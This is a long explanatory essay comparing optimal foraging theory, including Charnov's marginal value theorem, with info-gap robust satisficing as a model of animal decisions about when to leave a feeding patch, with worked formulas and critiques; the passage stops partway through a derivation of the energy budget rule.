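# Do Robust Satisficers Outperform Maximizers? Arguments from Foraging and Evolution

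## What maximizing and satisficing mean for a foraging animal

A small bird in winter must eat enough before nightfall to survive until morning. Late in the afternoon, it is feeding at a site where seeds are getting harder to find. It can stay and take what is left, or spend some of the remaining daylight flying to another site, which may be better or worse. Behavioural ecology, the study of how animals' behaviour affects their survival and reproduction, has dealt with choices like this since the 1960s. Its standard models assume that an animal forages to gain as much energy as it can per unit of time.

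In 2005 the ecologist Yohay Carmel and the decision theorist Yakov Ben-Haim proposed a rival account, which they called robust satisficing. The bird has a survival threshold, the least energy it must gain in the period to live through it, and its estimates of what the two sites will yield may be badly wrong. It should therefore choose the site that would still meet the threshold over the widest range of errors in those estimates, even if the other site looks richer. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, judged that a large number of the studies Carmel and Ben-Haim cited tend to support their account. They claim both that animals forage this way and that it works better in an uncertain environment, where a robust satisficer is supposed to do better than an intake maximizer, a bird that takes whichever option yields the most energy on its best estimate.

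### Optimal foraging theory and the marginal value theorem

The intake maximizer comes from optimal foraging theory, a family of mathematical models that goes back to two 1966 papers, one by Emlen and one by MacArthur and Pianka. *Optimal foraging* (Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov, 1977) reviewed the first ten years of this work and found that the models all assume that an animal's fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants, depends on how efficiently it forages, measured in some "currency" that is usually energy. They also assume that natural selection has produced animals that forage in ways that maximize this fitness.

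Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, explains that each model combines a decision, a currency and a set of constraints. The decision is what the animal controls, such as how long to stay at a feeding site, which biologists call a patch. The currency is what the model assumes the animal maximizes, most often its long-term average rate of energy intake. The constraints are the limits the animal works under. In the standard patch model, the animal cannot feed and look for a new patch at the same time, meets patches one after another at random, and already knows how good each type of patch is. The last of these is a strong assumption. Stephens thinks the word "optimal" is unfortunate because the theory does not identify a single best way to forage. The optimum depends on the currency and the constraints.

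The best-known result in the field concerns the bird's own choice, when to leave. The ecologist Eric Charnov published it in 1976 as the marginal value theorem. A patch yields quickly at first and then more slowly as the animal depletes it. Let g(t) be the energy gained after t minutes in the patch, and let T be the travel time between patches. If all patches are alike, each round of travelling and feeding takes T + t minutes and brings in g(t), so the average rate of intake is g(t) / (T + t). Setting the derivative of that rate to zero gives the best time to leave, t*:

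g′(t*) = g(t*) / (T + t*)

The left side is the patch's current yield, and the right side is the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel. Intake is highest when the animal leaves as the current yield falls to that average. If it stays longer, it collects food more slowly than it would on average by moving on, and if it leaves sooner, it travels too often. When patches differ in quality, the animal should leave all of them at the same current yield, so it should stay longer in the better ones.

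In one example, a bird finds 100t / (t + 10) of a patch's 100 seeds in t minutes, and flying between patches takes 10 minutes.

| Minutes in patch | Seeds found | Current yield (seeds per minute) | Average including travel (seeds per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 67 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The bird should leave after 10 minutes, with half the seeds still on the ground. If the flight took 40 minutes, it should stay for 20.

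According to Stephens, by 1990 biologists had found this link between longer journeys and longer stays almost everywhere they had looked for it. The evidence for exact predictions was much weaker. In 1986, he and John Krebs found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits in the 125 studies they tabulated, although about 64% of the studies had not set out to test quantitative predictions. Stephens concluded only that foraging animals tend to choose options that yield more food in less time, which many models besides strict rate maximization would predict.

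The theorem also fits the bird at dusk rather badly. It concerns an average over many patches, but the bird may have time for only one more flight. It also assumes the bird knows what the habitat yields, when part of the reason for staying in a patch may be to find out whether the patch is any good.

### Simon's satisficing

The idea of satisficing came from Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, who objected to economists' picture of a chooser who knows every option, can rank every outcome and has the computing power to find the best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a chooser who needs only to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at an "aspiration level". Someone selling a house, for example, might count any offer of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. This two-value scale ignores the seller's preference for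 $25,000 over $16,000, but Simon gave more than one reason for using it. Offers may arrive singly, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. And if extra money matters less and less to the seller, the two-value scale may be a fair approximation to a finer one. The scale describes the bird more accurately than the seller, because the bird's threshold separates survival from death.

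In Simon's procedure, the chooser identifies a set of satisfactory outcomes and then looks for an option whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set, which guarantees a satisfactory result. But there may be no such option, or there may be several, and the procedure has no rule for choosing in either case. Robust satisficing adds a rule by ranking options by how much error each can tolerate before it might miss the threshold.

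A 1956 sequel shifted the focus from the chooser to its surroundings, using the example of an organism looking for food. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2016) describes the organism as having only one goal, which is to eat. It can store a limited amount of energy, needs a minimum to survive, and rests once it has enough. It might live on a plain dotted with heaps of food, or in a maze of branching paths.

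The chance of starving in the maze is not hard to work out. Suppose that a proportion p of the branch points hold food, scattered at random, that d paths lead on from each point, and that the organism can see v moves ahead. Each move then brings d^v new points into view. If the organism can last H moves without a meal, it must catch sight of food within H − v moves to reach it in time. The probability that it fails is

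(1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v)

In an environment where food lies at one point in 1,000 and ten paths lead from each point, an organism that sees two moves ahead and can last 52 moves has 50 in which to spot food. It starves in about one search in 150. With enough storage for 100 moves of searching, it starves in about one in 22,000. In both cases it follows a simple rule, walking until it sees food and then going to it. Its safety comes from how dense the food is, how far it can see and how much it can store.

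Simon later turned the maze into a short story, "The Apple", which Club Troppo's *A short story by Herbert Simon* (2020) reproduces. A man named Hugo lives in a castle of one-way doors where a few rooms contain food. While he eats whatever he finds, the search takes about three hours a day and leaves ten for wandering and looking at the murals. Then he acquires a taste for white French bread, and later for ripe olives. Soon the search fills almost all his waking time, and he starts to lose weight. Hugo's trouble comes from his rising aspiration level, because satisficing takes more effort when the standard is higher.

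Many real animals have idle hours too. *Time resources and laziness in animals* (Herbers, 1981) explains them with a model that uses no optimization: the animal starts foraging when it is hungry and stops when it is full. For many combinations of activity level and food supply, the model animal spends less than half its time looking for food. A simple feeding rule is therefore enough to produce laziness, but this doesn't show that lazy animals are failing to maximize anything. An animal that risks meeting a hawk whenever it feeds may have good reason to stop early.

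### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

Simon's maze uses probabilities throughout, and his complaint was mainly about the limits of knowledge and calculation. The case for robust satisficing also depends on a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, and uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities, now usually called Knightian uncertainty. A bird that has found a good site on one flight in three faces a risk. If a storm has just stripped the wood and the bird has never experienced anything like it, that rate is no longer much help in predicting the next flight.

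Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) draw a finer distinction in *Satisficing*. They use "ambiguity" when the chooser knows every possible outcome but not the probabilities, and "uncertainty" when even the list of outcomes is incomplete. Planning a picnic involves uncertainty because things can happen that nobody thought of. They survey more than 60 years of research in economics, psychology and management, and conclude that satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing under risk but can outperform more complex strategies under uncertainty, where nobody can determine the best action.

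It therefore matters which of these conditions a foraging animal is in, and the answer may differ between a bird and its lineage. A young bird in its first winter may have no basis for assigning any probabilities. But if good and bad sites have occurred in steady proportions over thousands of generations, the bird may inherit habits that selection has fitted to those proportions. Full Knightian uncertainty seems most likely where conditions are new to both the species and the individual.

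### Intake, survival, reproductive value and selection

The economist Sidney Winter observed in 1964, in a passage Callebaut quotes, that any behaviour can be rationalized as maximizing in some way. For example, *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2019) defines satisficing as keeping food intake above a threshold instead of maximizing it, and then models it with a utility function in which extra food is worth little to an animal that already has plenty. Calling an animal a maximizer therefore means little without specifying what it maximizes, and the debate over foraging often conflates several possibilities.

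Maximizing intake means choosing the option with the highest expected energy. Suppose the bird needs 30 more seeds before dark. It will certainly find 32 if it stays, and it is equally likely to find 60 or 10 if it flies on. Flying on averages 35 seeds, so an intake maximizer does that.

A bird that maximizes its probability of survival stays, because staying always reaches the threshold and flying reaches it only half the time. Charnov's models don't capture this difference because they use only averages and assume that fitness rises with the rate of energy gain, as Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out in *Risky Theories*. (If the bird needed 40 seeds, flying would be its only chance, a reversal that biologists call the energy budget rule.) Robust satisficing is easily confused with maximizing the probability of survival, but a robust satisficer has no probabilities to work with. It chooses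 the option with the largest margin of error, and it takes a separate argument to show whether that option is also the one most likely to keep the bird alive.

Survival, too, is only part of fitness. An animal's reproductive value is its expected contribution to future generations, given its present state. One way of feeding might give the bird a 95% chance of living until spring but leave it so thin that it can expect to raise one chick, while another gives it a 90% chance and enough fat to raise 1.5. Counting only those chicks, the first option is worth 0.95 and the second 1.35. Maximizing survival therefore favors the first option and maximizing reproductive value favors the second, although both goals give the bird reason to avoid starving.

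Selection favours a behaviour when the inherited tendency towards it spreads more over the generations than rival tendencies do. The outcome depends on which rivals exist, and by Callebaut's account the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that an optimal state is only the best of a specified set of alternatives. It also depends on how chance events are distributed across the population, since a habit with a high average payoff may still die out if one bad winter kills every bird that has it. The biologists George Oster and Edward O. Wilson therefore regarded optimization models as provisional tools for making educated guesses about evolution.

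The bird doesn't have to calculate any of this. The marginal value theorem states a condition that the best leaving time satisfies, and Stephens warns against reading it as a rule that the bird follows by measuring its current yield and comparing it with the habitat's average. A bird that left after a set number of minutes without finding a seed might come close to the same result. *Trust your gut* (2018) notes that selection can favor a less accurate mechanism if it uses fewer of the animal's resources, for instance by needing a smaller brain. The animal in its model relies on the state of its body and does almost as well as one that updates probabilities perfectly.

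Simon's critique and the biologists' models therefore conflict less often than the terms "maximizing" and "satisficing" suggest. Simon was asking how a creature decides, whereas the optimality models describe the behaviour that selection has produced. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015) defends the models on this ground, arguing that the difficulty of computing an optimum is a fair objection to a theory of an animal's mental processes but irrelevant to a theory of its evolved behaviour. Equally, knowing an animal's decision rule does not reveal why the rule evolved. A bird that stops feeding once it is full uses something like a satisficing rule, but that rule might have spread because it kept intake high, because it kept birds alive through bad nights, or because it left them time to watch for hawks. To tell these explanations apart, biologists need cases where each predicts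 a different choice at the same feeding site.

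## The case for robust satisficing: a model of when to leave a feeding site

In 1992 the ecologist David Ward proposed satisficing as a rival to optimal foraging theory. Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, replied that nobody could test the idea. If satisficing means doing enough to survive and reproduce, then every living animal satisfices. A stricter version must specify the minimum an animal requires, and they thought any such minimum would be arbitrary. They also objected that almost any result would fit satisficing. A study of ground squirrels had found 63% of them foraging optimally, and Ward counted this against optimality because the other 37% did not. Nonacs and Dill asked whether the result would still count against it if 99% of the squirrels foraged optimally.

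Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, agreed that a theory of satisficing should make predictions that could fail, and set out to supply some. They used info-gap decision theory, a method Ben-Haim had developed for decisions in which the chooser has an estimate but does not know how wrong it is. Engineers, economists and conservation biologists had already applied it.

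### Energy gained by staying or moving

In the model, an animal feeding at one patch has t minutes of foraging left. It can spend all of them where it is, or it can move to another patch and spend them there, in which case the journey costs it c units of energy. The journey also takes time, but Carmel and Ben-Haim assume that this is short enough to ignore. The animal estimates that it will gain g₀ units a minute if it stays and g₁ units a minute if it moves. Its estimated totals are therefore

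staying: g₀t

moving: g₁t − c

Either estimate could be badly wrong. The yield of the current patch depends on how long the food lasts and which competitors arrive. The estimate for other patches is a guess based on the animal's own past experience and that of its ancestors, and conditions may have changed since.

In Carmel and Ben-Haim's version of the marginal value theorem, an intake maximizer moves whenever g₁t − c is larger than g₀t. Their satisficer only needs to gain Gmin, its survival threshold for the time remaining. If the estimates are right, staying and moving will often both meet that threshold, and the animal then chooses the option that can tolerate more error in the estimates.

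### How much error each choice can tolerate

Suppose each true rate differs from the animal's estimate by no more than some fraction α of that estimate. For an estimate of 5 units a minute, an α of 0.1 allows any true rate from 4.5 to 5.5, and an α of 0.2 allows any from 4 to 6. Each wider range contains the narrower ones. The animal does not know which ranges are wide enough to include the true rate, and it has no probabilities for the rates inside a range. Each value of α has a worst case, but there is no worst case overall because α has no upper limit.

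The robustness of a choice is the largest α at which the choice still meets the threshold for every rate in the range. To find it for staying, take the lowest rate that α allows, which is (1 − α)g₀. The animal survives at that rate if

(1 − α)g₀t ≥ Gmin

and solving for the largest such α gives

robustness of staying = 1 − Gmin / (g₀t)

For moving, the lowest rate is (1 − α)g₁, and the animal must also pay for the journey:

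(1 − α)g₁t − c ≥ Gmin

robustness of moving = 1 − (Gmin + c) / (g₁t)

If a choice would miss the threshold even when the estimate is exactly right, its robustness is zero.

Both formulas fall in a straight line as the threshold rises, since an animal that needs more can afford less error. When moving has the higher estimated total, the two lines cross. Setting the formulas equal gives the threshold at which they do so:

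Gmin = c g₀ / (g₁ − g₀)

Below this threshold staying is more robust, and above it moving is.

Suppose a bird has an hour left (t = 60). It estimates that its present site will yield 5 units a minute (g₀ = 5) and another site 6 (g₁ = 6). Flying there uses 30 units (c = 30). Staying should bring in 300 units and moving 330, so an intake maximizer moves. The lines cross at 30 × 5 / (6 − 5) = 150 units.

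| Survival threshold | Robustness of staying | Robustness of moving | More robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.833 | 0.778 | Stay |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.639 | Stay |
| 150 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Equal |
| 200 | 0.333 | 0.361 | Move |
| 300 | 0 | 0.083 | Move |

If the bird needs 100 units, a robust satisficer stays and an intake maximizer moves. If both sites then yield 65% less than the bird expected, staying brings in 105 units, which is enough, but moving brings in only 96. If the bird needs 200 units and both sites yield 35% less than expected, it survives only by moving, which brings in 204 units, while staying brings in 195.

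### When the two theories disagree

The intake maximizer and the robust satisficer make the same choice in most situations. Both stay if the current patch looks at least as good as the alternative, and both stay if too little time remains for a better patch to repay the journey. Both move if the alternative is better, there is time to profit from it and the animal needs a lot of energy. Carmel and Ben-Haim find that they part company only when three conditions hold together:

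- The animal estimates that its current patch yields less than the average elsewhere (g₀ < g₁).
- Much time remains for foraging, meaning more than c / (g₁ − g₀).
- The animal is under little stress, so its threshold is below c g₀ / (g₁ − g₀).

In that situation the maximizer leaves and the robust satisficer stays, so the model can be tested by observing animals. If animals in these conditions leave when the marginal value theorem predicts, or earlier, Carmel and Ben-Haim would reject robust satisficing. If they stay longer than the theorem predicts, and only in these conditions, the theorem should be rejected instead.

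The last two conditions are easier to understand as lengths of time. Dividing the threshold by g₀ gives the time the animal needs to collect it at the current patch, and c / (g₁ − g₀) is the time a better patch takes to repay the journey. The theories disagree when

Gmin / g₀ < c / (g₁ − g₀) < t

For a bird that needs 100 units, these times are 20, 30 and 60 minutes. It could collect all 100 units where it is in 20 minutes, but if it left, it would need 30 minutes to make up for the flight.

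Written this way, the conditions describe a fairly safe animal. Suppose the same bird has ten hours left instead of one. The gain from moving still takes 30 minutes to make up for the flight, so the theories disagree only if the bird could meet its needs at the current site in less than 30 minutes of those ten hours. With a threshold of 100 units, staying then has a robustness of 0.967 and moving 0.964. The robust satisficer still stays, but either choice would keep the bird alive unless the yield fell to less than a twenty-fifth of its estimate. Carmel and Ben-Haim think the three conditions may be very common, perhaps even the usual state of a foraging animal. They may well be right, but the more easily an animal can meet its needs, the less its survival depends on which site it chooses.

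The model cannot guide a bird that needs more food than either choice is expected to provide. If the bird needs 340 units, for example, both choices have a robustness of zero, so the rule cannot rank them. Moving is plainly the better gamble, because it would reach 340 if the new site were 3% richer than expected, whereas staying would need the current site to be 13% richer. Info-gap theory has a separate strategy for this case, but the foraging model doesn't include it. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, lists it as "opportune windfalling", which picks the option that needs the smallest favourable surprise to reach a target.

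Carmel and Ben-Haim only partly answer the complaint that the minimum is arbitrary. The minimum has a precise place in their formulas, and an experimenter who could measure it would know which way the animal should choose. But Carmel and Ben-Haim could not give it a value in any of the 26 published studies they used to test the model, and argued from the animals' easy living conditions that it must have been low.

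### Why the travel cost matters so much

The 2005 model applies the same fraction α to both estimates, so the animal is proportionally as uncertain about its current patch as about the one it might fly to. The greater robustness of staying therefore doesn't depend on the animal knowing its own patch better than one it has yet to visit.

The reversal happens only because the journey uses energy. If c is zero, the formulas become 1 − Gmin / (g₀t) and 1 − Gmin / (g₁t), and the patch with the higher estimate is more robust at every positive threshold, because cutting both estimates by the same proportion leaves the richer patch richer. A bird that needs 100 units would then have a robustness of 0.722 if it moves and 0.667 if it stays, so the robust satisficer and the maximizer would both move. But the actual journey uses 30 units however poor the new site turns out to be, and when yields are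 far below their estimates, those 30 units outweigh the new site's advantage.

The flight must also use extra energy for maximizing and robust satisficing to disagree. If it used no extra energy but took five minutes, during which the bird could not feed, moving would still bring in 330 units on the bird's estimates, from 55 minutes at 6 units a minute. But the poorer the new site turned out to be, the less energy the bird would lose by missing five minutes of feeding there. Moving would then be more robust than staying at every threshold. For a bird that needs 100 units, the robustness would be 0.697 for moving and 0.667 for staying. Carmel and Ben-Haim suggest travel time as one refinement of their model, but travel time alone would not produce the disagreement.

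The result also depends on the assumption that errors are proportional to the estimates. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger's objection that info-gap analyses rely on a single estimate, which may be heavily biased, and that the choice of a measure such as fractional deviation is likely to affect the outcome. The foraging model supports Sprenger's objection. Suppose the bird's estimates could both be wrong by the same number of units a minute, instead of by the same percentage. If it needs 100 units, staying tolerates an error of 3.33 units a minute and moving tolerates 3.83. Moving keeps that advantage of half a unit a minute at every threshold both choices can meet, even though the flight still uses up 30 units. The robust satisficer and the maximizer then do not disagree at any threshold.

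Some changes to the model favor staying. The model treats the energy needed for the flight as certain, but a headwind could increase it. If the bird could be wrong about this energy by the same fraction as it is about the yields, the lines would cross at 200 units instead of 150, and staying would be the more robust choice over a wider range of thresholds. So the prediction depends on which quantities the animal is unsure about and how its errors grow. We can't derive these facts about the animal and its habitat from the idea of robustness.

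### If the animal knows its current patch better

Carmel and Ben-Haim mention lower uncertainty in the current patch as another possible refinement, and this one makes the case for staying much stronger. Ben-Haim's lecture notes give a general formula that shows why. If an option has an estimated value v and an estimated error σ, and the chooser needs at least R, then

robustness = (v − R) / σ

An option with a higher estimated value can therefore be less robust if its error is larger. For the lines to cross, one option must have the higher estimate and the other the higher ratio of estimate to error, which can happen without a travel cost.

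Suppose the bird's percentage errors about its present site are half as large as its errors about the other one. Its robustness from staying then doubles, measured by the error at the unfamiliar site, and the crossing point rises from 150 units to about 279. A bird that needs 200 units would have moved before, but now it stays, because its robustness is 0.667 from staying and 0.361 from moving. The crossing point would still be about 257 if the bird lost nothing by flying, so it is high mainly because the bird knows its current site better.

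Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, takes this to its limit. The animal knows the yield of its current site exactly, knows the other site's only roughly, and pays nothing to travel. It has a total time T and decides how long to stay before it moves. If it stays for t and then leaves, its estimated gain is tg₀ + (T − t)g₁. Only the second part is uncertain, so the robustness is

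(tg₀ + (T − t)g₁ − Gmin) / ((T − t)s)

where s is the estimated error in g₁. Ben-Haim compares an animal that leaves after a tenth of the available time with one that leaves after four-tenths, when the current site yields 1 unit over the whole period and the other site an estimated 1.1. The later departure is more robust if the animal needs less than 1 unit, and the earlier departure if it needs more. The curves for any two leaving times cross at the same threshold, Tg₀, which is what the animal would get by never leaving.

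If the current site is certain to provide enough, staying until dark guarantees the animal's survival, and moving can only put that at risk. If the site is certain to provide too little, the animal must leave. Below the threshold Tg₀, robustness keeps growing the longer the animal stays, and above it, robustness is highest if the animal leaves at once, so the best choice is never to leave partway through the day.

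This version captures the intuition behind robust satisficing better than the 2005 model does. It describes the bird that needs 30 seeds and can be sure of 32 where it is. But foragers are rarely so certain. Even if a bird has measured its present yield perfectly, a flock of competitors may land beside it ten minutes later. An animal that has just arrived at a strange patch may also know it less well than one it left an hour ago. A robust satisficer is therefore not always reluctant to leave. If the bird in the example knew the other site twice as well as its own, moving would be the more robust choice at every threshold it could meet.

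### Constant yields and depleting patches

In Charnov's theorem, an animal leaves because its patch is running out. In the 2005 model, each patch yields the same amount per minute for as long as the animal stays, apart from errors in the animal's estimate.

The difference can be large. The patch in the previous section's example started with 100 seeds, and after ten minutes the bird had eaten half of them and was finding 2.5 a minute. A bird that expected this rate to last another hour would count on 150 more seeds from a patch that had only 50 left.

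Carmel and Ben-Haim offer their stay-or-move comparison as a prototype of the many optimality models whose predicted stays are too short, and do not claim that it is the best of them. One can bring depletion in by having the animal repeat the comparison as its current yield falls. With 6 units a minute available elsewhere, an hour left and a flight that costs 30 units, an intake maximizer leaves when the current yield drops below 5.5. A robust satisficer leaves when the yield drops below

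g₁ × Gmin / (Gmin + c)

which is 4.6 for a bird that needs 100 units. It stays while the yield falls from 5.5 to 4.6, and this is how a model about staying or moving becomes a prediction that animals will stay longer than the theorem allows. The threshold also shrinks as the bird eats. Once it needs only 50 more units, it will put up with a yield of 3.75, if an hour still remains.

But each time the bird repeats this comparison, it wrongly assumes that the yield will stop falling. Suppose instead that it foresees that a site now yielding 5 units a minute will average only 4 over the next hour. Staying is then worth 240 units, not 300. For a bird that needs 100, the robustness of staying drops to 0.583, below the 0.639 for moving, so the robust satisficer leaves. Allowing for depletion also gives a maximizer less reason to stay.

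Houston, Fayet and McNamara (2025), in *Optimal diving*, studied animals that feed underwater and found that the theorem's assumption of diminishing returns, that a patch yields less as an animal feeds, may not always be correct or even necessary. The length of a diver's stay depends on how much prey there is and how long its oxygen lasts. A constant yield may be realistic for a diver, but the diver leaves the patch partly to breathe, which the 2005 model does not account for.

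The two models also treat travel differently. The habitat average in Charnov's rule already includes the time spent travelling between patches. If g₁ is the same average, subtracting c from it counts travel twice, and without c the reversal disappears. If g₁ is instead the yield inside a fresh patch, the animal feeds at the fresh rate until dark and never travels again, which makes the other patch look better than any patch in Charnov's model.

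### How much error is worth guarding against

A bird that needs 100 units gains something by staying only if its estimates are very wrong. Suppose it could be sure that neither estimate was more than 20% too high. Staying would then guarantee 240 units and moving 258, so the bird would survive either way and would do better to take the extra food. A bird following the min-max rule would move, because that rule picks the option with the best worst case within a chosen amount of error. A robust satisficer would stay, because staying would still provide at least 100 units if yields were 65% below their estimates, and moving would not.

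A min-max chooser has to know how wrong its estimates could be, while a robust satisficer has to know how much it needs. Ben-Haim argues in the 2011 paper that under severe uncertainty, a chooser may be more confident about its needs. This seems reasonable for a bird. Hunger gives it some information about its reserves, but it may have no comparable information about how much a storm has changed the wood. The argument doesn't show that very large errors happen, though. If yields never fall by 60%, a bird that stays to guard against a 65% fall gives up food for no benefit.

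People do not always behave as robust satisficers. A 2010 study by Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes, included in Technion's list of info-gap research, *Theoretical Biology*, examined people making rapid choices between two alternatives. Answering faster allowed more attempts but caused more mistakes, and only about 30% of the subjects balanced speed and accuracy in the way that earned the most. The study examined whether the other 70% were protecting themselves against uncertainty. If they were uncertain about the delay before the next trial, a min-max rule fitted their results well and was more likely to explain them than robust satisficing was. If they were uncertain about the clarity of the signal, neither rule fitted adequately. These subjects were not foraging and could not starve, so the result is weak evidence about birds. But it shows that a departure from the maximum is not enough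 to identify robust satisficing, because other cautious rules also predict such departures.

### The argument that robustness increases fitness

Carmel and Ben-Haim warn that an animal that only tries to maximize its intake may endanger itself, because a maximal intake has no robustness. This is true only if the animal needs the full amount it expects. A bird that moves and needs all 330 of its expected units will fall short if the new site is even slightly worse than estimated. But as Ben-Haim points out, the same is true of every decision. A bird that stays and needs all 300 of its expected units has no margin either. The lack of robustness comes from needing the full estimated amount, and an intake maximizer may need much less. If it moves because 330 is more than 300, but needs only 100 units to survive, its robustness is 0.639, the same as that of any other bird that moves and needs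 100.

Carmel and Ben-Haim's main argument for the fitness value of robustness is a syllogism. Its premises are that an animal must take in enough energy to survive and that, when it selects a patch, a more reliable supply of sufficient energy is preferable to a less reliable one. They conclude that the optimal strategy is to make sufficient intake as reliable as possible.

The premises are hard to dispute, but they do not establish the conclusion. A more reliable supply is preferable if the options are otherwise alike. Where the two theories disagree, however, the less reliable option offers more food. Extra food can matter even to an animal that has already secured its survival, for example by leaving it in better condition to breed. The syllogism also depends on the meaning of "reliable". The word usually describes a supply that seldom fails, but in the model it describes one that fails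 only if the estimates are badly wrong, which does not necessarily mean that it fails less often.

Carmel and Ben-Haim recognize that connecting robustness with fitness is unusual. Biologists already use models in which an animal's best choice depends on facts about its body or surroundings, such as its energy reserves, its breeding condition or the danger from predators. Robustness is "epistemic", meaning that it concerns what the animal knows. Two birds with the same fat reserves in the same wood can have different margins of error because their estimates differ. But a bird's survival through a hard winter depends on how much food it finds, so robustness can affect fitness only by affecting which sites birds choose.

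Carmel and Ben-Haim also concede that more energy is better than less, and they describe the animal's problem as a Pareto trade-off between energy and robustness. An option is Pareto optimal if no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. At a threshold of 100 units, staying offers an estimated 300 units with a robustness of 0.667, and moving offers 330 with 0.639. Neither beats the other on both counts, so both are Pareto optimal. The animal still optimizes, but not for energy alone. Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, argues in *The satisficing vs optimizing debate* that the useful question is always what one optimizes and what one satisfices. Carmel and Ben-Haim's forager satisfices its energy intake and optimizes its robustness.

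A Pareto trade-off leaves open how much food an animal should give up for a wider margin of error. The model's rule settles this by ranking the choices on robustness alone, which can give strange results. Suppose the other site yields 10 units a minute instead of 6, and the bird needs only 25 units. Staying has a robustness of 0.917 and moving has 0.908, so the robust satisficer stays. It gives up 270 of the 570 units it could expect elsewhere for a margin of error less than one percentage point wider.

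## The optimal-foraging reply: a survival threshold can itself be maximized for

Optimal foraging theorists can accept most of the case for robust satisficing and still hold that the animal is maximizing something. Suppose a bird passes up a richer site to be surer of living through the night. If food beyond its survival threshold would not help it leave more descendants, the energy it gives up does not reduce its fitness. Long stays in feeding patches would then count against the assumption that animals maximize their intake, but not against the wider theory that selection has made them good at maximizing something.

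### Survival as the quantity maximized

The reply uses a value function, V(x), which gives the worth to the bird of ending the day with x units of energy. Biologists measure this worth as reproductive value. In the simplest case, the bird dies overnight if x is below its threshold R and does equally well at any amount above it:

V(x) = 0 if x is below R

V(x) = 1 if x is at least R

The expected value of a feeding site is then 0 times the probability of falling short plus 1 times the probability of reaching R, which equals the probability of survival. A bird that chooses the site with the highest expected value is therefore a maximizer, although to someone who recorded only its energy intake, it would seem to want enough and not care about more. This value function is the same two-value scale that Simon used for the house seller.

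Carmel and Ben-Haim come close to conceding the point when they call the most reliable choice "an optimal selection strategy" in their syllogism. They also anticipate the objection that a robust satisficer is only an optimal forager with poor information. They answer that under optimal foraging theory, an animal's rules should approximate the best strategy, whereas a satisficing rule isn't meant to approximate the strategy that gains the most energy. This distinguishes their forager from an intake maximizer, but not from a bird that maximizes its chance of survival, since that bird isn't trying to gain the most energy either.

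Carmel and Ben-Haim have a better answer. Calculating a chance of survival requires a probability distribution for the food, and they argue that a strategy chosen to suit one distribution may do badly if that distribution is wrong, especially in its tails, where the rare disastrous days lie. This is a serious problem for a bird that has to calculate the odds, but less so for natural selection. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, note that arguments from reproductive value assume only that nature averages over the individuals that survive and reproduce, so inherited habits can suit the odds even if no bird has ever known them. The optimal-foraging reply is weaker where conditions are new to the species.

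### Ward's proposal and the ant colonies

When Ward proposed satisficing in 1992, he complained that optimal foraging theory had no competitors. In the title of a 1993 note, he called for "multiple working hypotheses". Stephens and Krebs had already objected in their 1986 textbook that satisficing makes no testable predictions.

Nonacs and Dill thought Ward had misunderstood what he was attacking. They replied that optimization is a way of constructing many competing hypotheses. An animal must divide its effort between feeding, finding mates, caring for young and avoiding predators. Each model covers a few of these demands and specifies what the animal maximizes, so a biologist can reject one model and keep another. They thought ecologists should avoid testing only the most general claim, that a perfectly adapted animal leaves as many offspring as possible, because it is true by definition.

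Part of the dispute was about Nonacs and Dill's own experiments. They had fed colonies of the ant *Lasius pallitarsis* on liquid diets of five strengths, the weakest one-sixteenth as concentrated as the strongest. The difference in growth between colonies on the full-strength and half-strength diets was not statistically significant. Ward inferred that ants could satisfice by treating the two diets alike. But when Nonacs and Dill offered colonies two patches that differed only in concentration, the ants always favoured the more concentrated food.

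The more informative experiment put the richer food in a patch where foragers were more likely to die. A colony that maximized energy would always use the dangerous patch, and one that minimized deaths would always use the safe one. The ants did neither. The difference in expected colony growth between the patches accounted for about 82% of the variation in how much colonies used the dangerous one, while the difference in calories did not significantly predict it. Colonies used the two patches equally when the extra growth from the richer food roughly made up for the weight of the ants lost collecting it.

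This is good evidence that an animal can forgo energy and still be maximizing something measurable. Nonacs and Dill imagine a satisficing colony as one that only wants to keep growing and to keep its worker numbers from falling. Such a colony would have no reason to trade food against deaths at that particular rate. The choice between full- and half-strength food is harder to explain by growth, since growth barely differed. Perhaps the colonies gained a little that the experiment failed to detect, or perhaps ants prefer stronger food because it is usually better.

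Ward also used "satisficing" for the behaviour of animals that lack the time or information to find the best option and rely on rules of thumb. Nonacs and Dill answered that a poor rule would not last, because animals with a better rule would displace those with the poor one. If an animal has less than a second to decide, a quick and fairly accurate rule may be the best one available, and it will be optimal in a model that includes the time limit. Nonacs and Dill concluded that satisficing is only another name for the null hypothesis, since nobody can show that an animal does less than its best without first working out what its best would be.

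That conclusion doesn't apply to the info-gap model, which came 12 years later and specifies both a quantity to maximize and when an animal should stay put. Once a theory specifies these, whether to call it "satisficing" matters much less. The biological question is whether selection favours choices that maximize robustness, the probability of survival, or something else.

### The energy budget rule

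Maximizing survival and maximizing intake predict different choices when two sites offer the same average amount of food but one is much more variable. An intake maximizer has no preference between the sites. A bird that needs a threshold amount to survive does, and which site it prefers depends on whether it expects to reach that threshold.

Stephens showed why in 1981, using a small winter bird that must commit itself to one way of feeding for the rest of the day. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. The bird's energy at dusk follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird survives if it has more than R. Define

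z = (R − μ) / σ

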